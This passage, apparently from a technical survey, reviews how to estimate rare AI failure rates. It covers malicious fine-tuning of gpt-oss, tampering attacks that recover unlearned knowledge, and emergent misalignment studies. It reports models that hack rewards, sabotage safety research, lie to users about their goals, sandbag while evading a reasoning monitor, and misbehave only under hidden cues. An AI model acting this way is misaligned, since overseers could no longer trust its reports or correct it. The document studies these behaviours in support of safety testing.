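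Eshra and colleagues stress that the results do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The prompts are strings of tokens selected using the surrogate's geometry, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Changing the surrogate moved some estimates for other models by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers checked four estimates against direct sampling, but all four were higher than the estimates for Claude.

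*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a jailbreak succeeds across a population of users. That rate also depends on the share of users assumed to be attackers. To estimate the failure rate in real traffic, a developer would have to average fixed-prompt rates over the prompts users actually send. The forecasts for untested requests described earlier start from fixed-prompt rates too, but they concern the worst request rather than the average.

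### How to score the estimates

Researchers can compare these methods on events with known rates, but the ranking depends on how they score errors. Squared error gives rare events almost no weight. A 10% relative error on a rate of 1% adds 10⁻⁶ to the total, while estimating zero for a rate of 10⁻⁶ adds only 10⁻¹². Dividing each error by the true rate fixes this but, as noted earlier, favours underestimates.

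Errors on a log scale, such as the quantile log error that Yang and colleagues use, penalise tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates equally. But a researcher can sometimes lower their expected penalty by reporting a lower rate than they expect. Suppose they think a failure rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. The expected rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but reporting 10⁻⁵ minimises the expected squared log error. A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive, because the expected penalty is lowest when the researcher reports the expected rate.

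The adjustable scores described earlier, which Parulekar and Liu proposed in July 2026, are proper scoring rules called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. The penalty for reporting p when the true rate is q is

B(q, p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. A larger α penalises underestimates more relative to overestimates, and α = 1.5 treats them about equally. ARC's score was infinite at zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those rates in practice. When they tested the same benchmark without the adjustment, the searches over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the activation method tended to overestimate their rates.

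Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by q^(α−2) so that the same relative error counts equally at every rate. This weight depends on the true rate, so it can restore the earlier incentive. In the example, the best report returns to 10⁻⁵ with α = 1.5 but stays at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with α = 2, because the weight is then always 1. Setting α = 2 also penalises underestimates more heavily, which makes it a good choice for safety tests.

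### Checking a figure from a variant

A method can check an estimate from a variant only if it estimates the same quantity, with the same prompt, sampling settings and judge. This rules out the rates from ARC's experiment and RareTrap, which are calculated across prompts. Direct sampling, weighted ensemble sampling and the Markov chain method all qualify.

Direct sampling is the simplest check for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴. If the estimate from a variant is 2 × 10⁻⁵ but the true rate is 10⁻⁴, as in the two-mode example, 100,000 rollouts from the target would contain about ten failures instead of the two expected from the estimate.

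At rates near 10⁻⁵, weighted ensemble sampling may take less compute than direct sampling. For the toxic stories, a standard error of 25% would take about 600,000 rollouts with the best version and 1.3 million with direct sampling. The best version needs access to the model's activations, and the software has to score partial outputs as well as complete ones. As with reweighting, a high result is more informative than a low one, so an estimate far above the variant's figure is strong evidence that the measurement on the variant missed something.

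The Markov chain method is easier for outsiders to use, because it needs only a model that will continue a given text. Yang and colleagues' test used 128,000 outputs per estimate, and the estimate for "atten" was 35% too low. An estimate of zero from this method should not count as evidence that the true figure is low.

Both checks lose much of their independence if researchers guide them with the same signal they used to build the variant. If a variant learned to begin with "Sure, here is how", and the software also favours partial outputs that begin that way, both estimates could miss outputs that give a warning and then comply. Grouping outputs by their activations is safer because it doesn't require researchers to guess how the failure begins. For rates below about 10⁻⁶, neither method has yet given accurate estimates in these tests, so an independent check would take millions of direct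 rollouts.

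## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

A failure rate describes a model as its developer trained it, but once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained harmful versions of it to find out how much the model could help an attacker. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this *malicious fine-tuning* in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

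Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk from attackers who can train the refusals away, and people had already published "uncensored" copies of many open models. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained one variant to stop refusing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

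OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To match this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful outputs.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also covers AI self-improvement. The researchers left self-improvement out of the study because gpt-oss was far from the "High" threshold for it, and a little more training was unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

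### What the altered versions could do

The researchers compared the variants with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed model o3, and with human experts where expert scores were available. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both domains.

In biology, fine-tuning raised scores on many tests, mostly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser better. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On OpenAI's four internal tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

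Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

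Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and, according to the model card, concluded that the model did not reach High even with this fine-tuning. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

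### Ceilings and rates

Let A be the set of alterations that an attacker could afford, and let s(a) be the model's score on a dangerous task after alteration a. The ceiling is then

ceiling = maximum of s(a) over all a in A

Researchers can try only a few of these alterations, so apart from sampling noise, the ceiling is at least as high as their best score. A successful variant proves that an attacker with the same resources could reach that capability, but a failed one puts an upper limit on what an attacker could reach only if the researchers' training was at least as effective as the attacker's would be.

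This inference does not require the variant to fail in the same way as the target, so importance weights and coverage are not needed. But it cannot show how often the unaltered model misbehaves. For example, on one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. In the cybersecurity tests, the model never refused, but it could do little damage because it lacked the skill.

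A ceiling also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

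Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model freely, but they can look for prompts that get around its safety training, and no developer can test every prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether altering a model could show how much outsiders might achieve with such prompts.

The researchers applied eight "unlearning" methods, meant to remove particular knowledge while preserving everything else, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This produced 65 models with suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompting attacks and six tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights. They measured success by accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing would score about 25%.

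The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods. The last column is a score, out of 1, for the quality of the model's conversation before any attack.

| Model | No attack | Best prompting attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
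| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

After Representation Rerouting, fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps recovered most of the knowledge. A tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that the method had removed nearly all of it.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompting attack that only its own staff on the team could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

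Fine-tuning therefore gave a fairly reliable upper limit on how well these prompts worked, but such a limit can be too high to predict it well. Milder alterations, such as pruning (removing some of the weights) or fine-tuning on harmless text, followed the success of prompting more closely. Che and colleagues also tried to predict the best prompting attack's success from other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83, when tampering attacks were among them.

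The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all but one of the models were checkpoints from just eight training runs, and all came from the same small model. Tampering also doesn't always raise scores more than prompting does. On the original model, with nothing unlearned, prompting raised the score by five points and tampering by only one. In a smaller test on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

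These results measure how much knowledge an attack can recover, not how often the model fails on ordinary requests. That failure rate could be very low even if fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards in minutes.

### Capability lost in the alteration

The model in the last row of the table could barely hold a conversation, although its result looks like a successful defence. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against malicious fine-tuning, assumes that an attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable. A variant that was damaged while losing its refusals would therefore understate the maximum harmful capability an attacker could get from the original model.

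Wallace and colleagues checked for this with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. After they adjusted the training settings, their variant kept its score while refusing almost no unsafe requests. This rules out broad damage but not the loss of a narrower skill. Most of their biology tests used harmless questions that the original model would also answer, so comparing the two versions on those tests is a further check.

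Some developers list in their system cards which versions they tested, with and without refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, several safety-trained ones and the final release candidate. Testing the release candidate matters because an early snapshot may lack abilities the model gained later. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed whether developers had used helpful-only variants and whether they had tested the version they released.

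Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 illustrates the difference between a ceiling (the most a model can do) and a rate (how often it does it). Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, while the fully trained model refused to try. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model could run such a campaign.

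OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra for the "Critical" biology threshold, the level above High, and published its scores alongside the released model's.

| Prediction task | Released model | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

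The helpful-only version did better on two tasks and worse on the third. The card doesn't explain the differences, which could reflect noise, lost capability or refusals. For the protein task, OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores in its results table. This is a sensible precaution, since either score is evidence of what the model can do. All the scores were well below the thresholds. On an older protein-binding test, both versions scored zero, although the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%, so Astra could probably score above zero. OpenAI has retired that test.

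For the High tests, OpenAI instead used the released model and counted every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the scores it reports for several of its own tests. That method would give Astra about 86% on OpenAI's test, assuming the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest. Counting refusals as correct avoids this assumption, but it gives an upper limit only for the model as it stands, because further training could improve its answers to the questions it got wrong.

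Models may also hide what they can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform without being told to. If a model were concealing an ability, removing its refusals would not reveal it, but training that rewards correct answers, as in malicious fine-tuning, would be more likely to.

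### Whether OpenAI tried hard enough

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning sets a ceiling on gpt-oss's harmful capabilities only if it worked at least as well as a real attacker's would. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left out important skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools and did not add back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training data.

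In reply, OpenAI's researchers point to the strength of their training methods and to several further attempts that gained little. In cybersecurity, none of the additional methods improved scores by more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from many attempts did not help either. gpt-oss also performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction in biology data. This suggests that an attacker would gain little from adding such data back. These results make it less likely that an easy improvement exists, but they can't rule out untried methods.

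METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, plus one partly addressed. Following one recommendation, OpenAI added training on finding errors in laboratory protocols. This skill was especially important because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that METR considered.

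METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve its report, and recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. The review was also narrow in scope and excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result for others to build on.

That example weakens the argument that few people could afford such training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cost of running and retraining the largest open models concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. But a group that makes a harmful version can distribute it to everyone else.

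There is also no agreed standard for how much effort developers should put into adversarial fine-tuning tests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such tests before release. They warn that the results can depend heavily on the training data and settings, and that most research has neglected other ways of altering models, such as merging them. A developer could therefore make a weak attempt to draw out a model's harmful capabilities and report a low ceiling on them, and outsiders would have few similar tests to compare it with.

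### Later advances and the choice of baseline

Even a thorough test measures only what attackers could do when it was run. Published weights remain available as training methods and tools improve, and Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded more than three million times a month. Attackers can also now use much stronger models to prepare training data. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months after gpt-oss, as High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, whereas o3 was below High in both.

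Attackers will plausibly usually prefer a newer open model to an improved version of an old one, so the risk that gpt-oss adds to that from other open models should shrink over time. The total risk may not. If a new method made many old models dangerous at once, the availability of alternatives to gpt-oss would not reduce the total danger.

The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its competitors. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. They reply that this makes gpt-oss look relatively stronger and so probably exaggerates how much its release added. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, overestimating that effect is more cautious than underestimating it.

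The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because someone using o3 through OpenAI's service had to get past its refusals and could lose access, while someone running gpt-oss privately faces no such controls. A slightly weaker model without controls could therefore be more useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues partly allow for this in the biology tests by using a version of o3 without refusals, which represents what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

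gpt-oss performed below o3, but this shows that it was below High only if OpenAI was right to classify o3 as below High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore check whether the fine-tuning was reasonable, but not how close the result came to OpenAI's threshold for High.

Relative comparisons can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last, every developer can say that its release adds little, even though ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute level of risk as well as how much risk it adds beyond existing models.

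## Emergent misalignment and the original model's own tail

In malicious fine-tuning, researchers train a copy of the target model to cause the harm they want to measure. In emergent misalignment, training a copy on one narrow kind of bad example can produce a broadly misaligned variant. But the variant's harms are informative about the target only if they come from the target's own *tail*, the failures it already produces at very low rates.

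### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect, which they described in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, and these included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

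Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so training on insecure code seems to cause broad misalignment mainly when the model gives the code to users who don't know it is insecure. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, a co-author of the original paper, says weaker models showed much less of the effect with the insecure-code dataset. He suggests they may not have understood why the answers were harmful.

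Many datasets besides insecure code can cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with incorrect advice on eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of that work, gives the example of a user who needs money quickly. The unmodified GPT-4o suggested freelancing and selling valuables, while a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

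### Rare in the target or absent from it

Unmodified GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues used it as a baseline. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, so its average failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing failure 50 times or a million times more common, or it may have produced behavior that the original model would never show in practice.

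The target gives every possible text some probability, so the size of that probability matters. If the target would recommend a bank robbery once in 100,000 answers, a busy service would give that advice every day, and the variant has exposed a real fault in the target. At a rate of one in 10²⁰, no user would ever see the advice, and the fault comes from the fine-tuning.

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens harmful tendencies the original model already has. Another is that the harms depend on the data and the training recipe, so a different recipe would have produced different harms. Both could be partly right, since a recipe may strengthen some of the original model's failures, leave others as rare as before, and add a few new ones.

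### Features that predate the fine-tuning

The best evidence for existing tendencies comes from GPT-4o's internal activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on only certain kinds of text. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training data, so its features predate any fine-tuning on bad advice. They then looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning. They picked 1,000 candidates from the 2.1 million features, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

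The strongest of the ten features responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the activations of unmodified GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies made them less misaligned. The proposed explanation is that a model can fit bad training answers by becoming more like a character who would give them, and so picks up that character's other habits. The change was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer.

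These results show that GPT-4o could represent such a character before the fine-tuning, but not that it sometimes behaves like one. A steered copy of GPT-4o is itself a variant, so its failures need the same correction as any other steered copy's before they can be used to estimate the target's failure rate. The one link to the target's own behaviour is that, in the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, the feature is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an abnormal character. This connects the feature to failures that unusual prompts can cause, but not to rare failures on ordinary prompts.

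Emergent misalignment also relies partly on mechanisms already present in the original model. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used a fine-tuned model's answers to find a small set of parameters that supported the misbehaviour but mattered little for ordinary tasks. They set these parameters to zero in the original model and then fine-tuned it. The model still learned the narrow bad behaviour, but it became less misaligned on other subjects than it otherwise would have. In most cases, zeroing parameters found with one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. The same mechanisms could, however, produce different harms after different training.

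In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes safety training and lets the pre-trained model's behaviour return. Giordani took a harmful answer published by Betley and colleagues, in which a model that is offered a wish says it would like to kill humans who are dangerous to it, and compared the probabilities that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B assigned to that answer. The probabilities were similar for the pre-trained version and the one fine-tuned on insecure code, but much lower for the instruction-tuned version, which is the target here.

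The paper's appendix weakens this result, because the instruction-tuned version also gives lower probabilities to harmless text. The table shows the log probability of a complete answer, averaged over 400 examples from each dataset.

| Text scored | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned (target) | Fine-tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers to factual questions | −43 | −77 | −34 |
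| Ordinary helpful answers | −95 | −124 | −82 |
| Harmful instructions | −171 | −235 | −165 |

Instruction tuning narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so almost any text from another source becomes less probable. The model may therefore assign a harmful answer a low probability as much for its style as for its harm. A test based on these probabilities needs harmless answers in a similar style for comparison.

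### Three organisms with shared attention heads

If emergent misalignment comes from tendencies in the target, models trained on different bad data should misbehave through the same internal parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for such parts in three *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately misalign in order to study them. All three started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One was trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, their misalignment rates were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

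Haseeb and Tahir then ranked the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, by how far each pushed the model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three organisms. In a further test, they replaced the outputs of each organism's top five heads with the outputs those heads would have had in the unmodified model. The next table shows the misalignment rates on nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

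| Organism | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, though nine prompts is a small sample and each organism comes from a single training run.

The researchers also measured how fine-tuning changed each model's preference between fixed pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned. For each pair, they subtracted the aligned answer's average log probability per token from the misaligned answer's, then compared this difference with the unmodified model's. On ten validation pairs, the preference moved towards the misaligned answer by 0.290 for the medical and sports organisms and 0.296 for the financial one.

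Because the medical organism wrote all of the answers, the near-perfect agreement shows only that the other two organisms came to favour the medical organism's harms. The test can't detect harms that only the financial or sports organism would produce, so it probably overstates how much the three have in common. An answer may also suit the style of the organism that wrote it, and the comparison with the unmodified model doesn't remove this bias.

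The test also doesn't connect the harms to the target. A shift of 0.29 is a change in relative preference, and the misaligned answer could have been fairly unlikely or astronomically unlikely before the shift. Haseeb and Tahir don't report how often the unmodified model gives misaligned answers. Their results suggest that the organisms resemble each other, but don't establish whether they resemble the target's tail.

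### Different data, different harms

The three organisms were also trained on similar data, all of it bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in activation space that separate misaligned from aligned behaviour in several fine-tuned models. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

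The kind of harm also depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal actions less often than models trained on obviously wrong advice.

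Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured this on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested the 104 resulting models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each kind, they calculated how far fine-tuning had moved the rate from its starting point towards 100%, so a shift of 0.2 means the rate rose by a fifth of the possible increase.

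The researchers then compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored the same on the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues. In 68% of these pairs, the shift for at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.2. Many of the pairs came from different original models, which could explain some of the differences, and the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once. But the datasets still differed when the researchers averaged results over the same eight models. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics also gave a score of zero, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

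This variety limits what we can learn about the target from a variant's failures. If every dataset made all of a target's failures more common by the same factor, variants of that target with equal failure rates would also have the same mix of failures. Their mixes differ, so at most one can match the target's. The differences could arise because training created new harms or because it strengthened different parts of the target's existing tail. Either way, the variants would give poor coverage for importance sampling, as did the variant that favoured mode A in the earlier example.

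The training data also affects which prompts get harmful answers. Li and colleagues tested 822 user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the data received more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The correlation in the unmodified models was only −0.07, though their greedy answers would hide most rare failures. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The prompts on which a variant behaves worst may therefore reflect its training data more than the original model.

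Misaligned models keep some trace of the earlier model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned models with those of the pre-trained model, question by question. On two sets of 320 and 1,414 questions, the average correlation was about 0.3, so the pre-trained model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores. Noise in the scores would make the relationship look weaker than it is. The comparison also uses the model from before safety training, which may have changed the tail.

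Some target models hardly respond to this kind of fine-tuning, so their fine-tuned copies would be no help in measuring the originals. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers suggest that their fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched.

### Cheating on coding tasks

A developer would be unlikely to train a model on thousands of deliberately flawed answers by accident. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a Claude model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, as Anthropic does for its products, but the model could get a high score on some of the tasks by cheating, which is called *reward hacking*.

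As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to the tasks. Evans says it tried to sabotage safety research when the researchers used it as a coding assistant. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own rollouts, so it can pick up a cheat only if it sometimes produces one. The original model must therefore have cheated at least occasionally under those training conditions. The same argument doesn't apply to the sabotage and deception, because the training didn't reward them. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones. Safety training made little difference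 when they used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to copy answers from a dataset. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when the model learns from its own outputs, which would make reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning at strengthening existing tendencies.

Even so, the Anthropic variant mainly shows what a developer could end up with if some training tasks allowed cheating, which is a risk for future models. A model already trained without those tasks could have a much lower failure rate.

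Developers may also create this kind of variant unintentionally. According to Evans, researchers found some unintended misalignment in Anthropic's helpful-only models. Wang and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of GPT-4o a misalignment score of 7%, partly because it suggested suicide to vulnerable users. These models can still help measure a capability ceiling, but the harm they do unprompted is not evidence of how the released model behaves.

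### Misalignment that needs a cue

A variant can also look safe on the usual questions but give misaligned answers under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they instructed it in the system prompt to write its answer as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rate under the same prompt was 31.2%.

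The cue doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest consisted of harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good examples reduces misalignment but doesn't always remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a larger gap between settings in the model that had learned to cheat. Safety training on chat prompts removed its misalignment on similar prompts, but up to 70% remained on some tests where the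 model worked as an agent.

One of the original controls also turned out to produce some misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions mentioned a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

These cues seem to come from the fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant, a technique meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other settings. Afterwards, even a prompt telling the model to be maximally truth-seeking could make it misbehave. The same prompt did not affect the unmodified model or one trained on secure code. A tester who finds such a cue knows when the variant fails but may still know nothing about when the target does. A tester who doesn't know the training data could easily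 miss the variant's failures.

### Testing in both directions

Researchers could test directly whether a variant's harmful outputs belong to the target's tail. They could measure how likely the target is to produce those outputs, to see whether it could plausibly have written them. They could also collect the target's rare failures and check whether the variant produces the same kinds.

The importance weights from earlier sections give an exact way to combine the two checks. As before, a failure's weight is (μ/r) · q\*/q_E, where μ and q\* are the target's failure rate and distribution of failures, and r and q_E are the variant's. Taking logarithms and averaging over each model's failures gives

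average over the variant's failures = ln(μ/r) − KL(q_E‖q\*)

average over the target's failures = ln(μ/r) + KL(q\*‖q_E)

If we score only the variant's outputs, a low average could mean that the target rarely fails or that it fails in other ways. Subtracting this average from the average over the target's own failures cancels the unknown failure rate. The result is the sum of the two KL divergences between the models' failure distributions, which is zero only if both models fail in the same proportions.

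The table applies this to the earlier two-mode example, where the target usually warns before complying and the variant almost always complies bluntly.

| Failures scored | Average log weight if the mixes matched | Average log weight in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The variant's | −8.3 | −9.9 |
| The target's | −8.3 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0 | 10.3 |

A researcher could not detect the problem from the variant's failures alone. Their average of −9.9 is what the researcher would expect from a matching variant if the target's failure rate were 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true rate. The problem is obvious from the target's own failures, because the variant is less likely than the target to produce most of them.

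In long answers, differences in wording would also widen the gap. Researchers would need to score the failures and sort them by kind, and to score harmless answers for comparison, as Giordani's results show. They would also need to test prompts with and without cues from the training data.

No study of emergent misalignment appears to have run both checks. Giordani scored a published harmful answer under the target but did not collect the target's own failures. Haseeb and Tahir scored one organism's answers under the unmodified model but reported only the change in preference. Reichherzer and colleagues came closest when they compared reweighting and coverage, but their work concerned insecure code.

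The likely obstacle is the compute needed to find the target's failures. A first trial could use less compute by choosing a target already trained on a small amount of bad data, like the small model whose rare emergent misalignment Aranguri and McGrath amplified. That model gave about one harmful answer in 10,000, so a million rollouts would produce about 100 failures to compare with those of a copy trained on more of that data.

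## Models with planted behaviours as tests of audits

A variant with a planted behaviour can test an audit even if the variant's failures are nothing like the target's. The auditor, which may be a person, an AI agent or a tool that reads the model's activations, isn't told what the behaviour is. The share of planted behaviours that the auditor finds is the *detection rate*. A developer can use this rate to decide how much to trust the same audit when it finds nothing wrong with the target.

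### What a clean audit means

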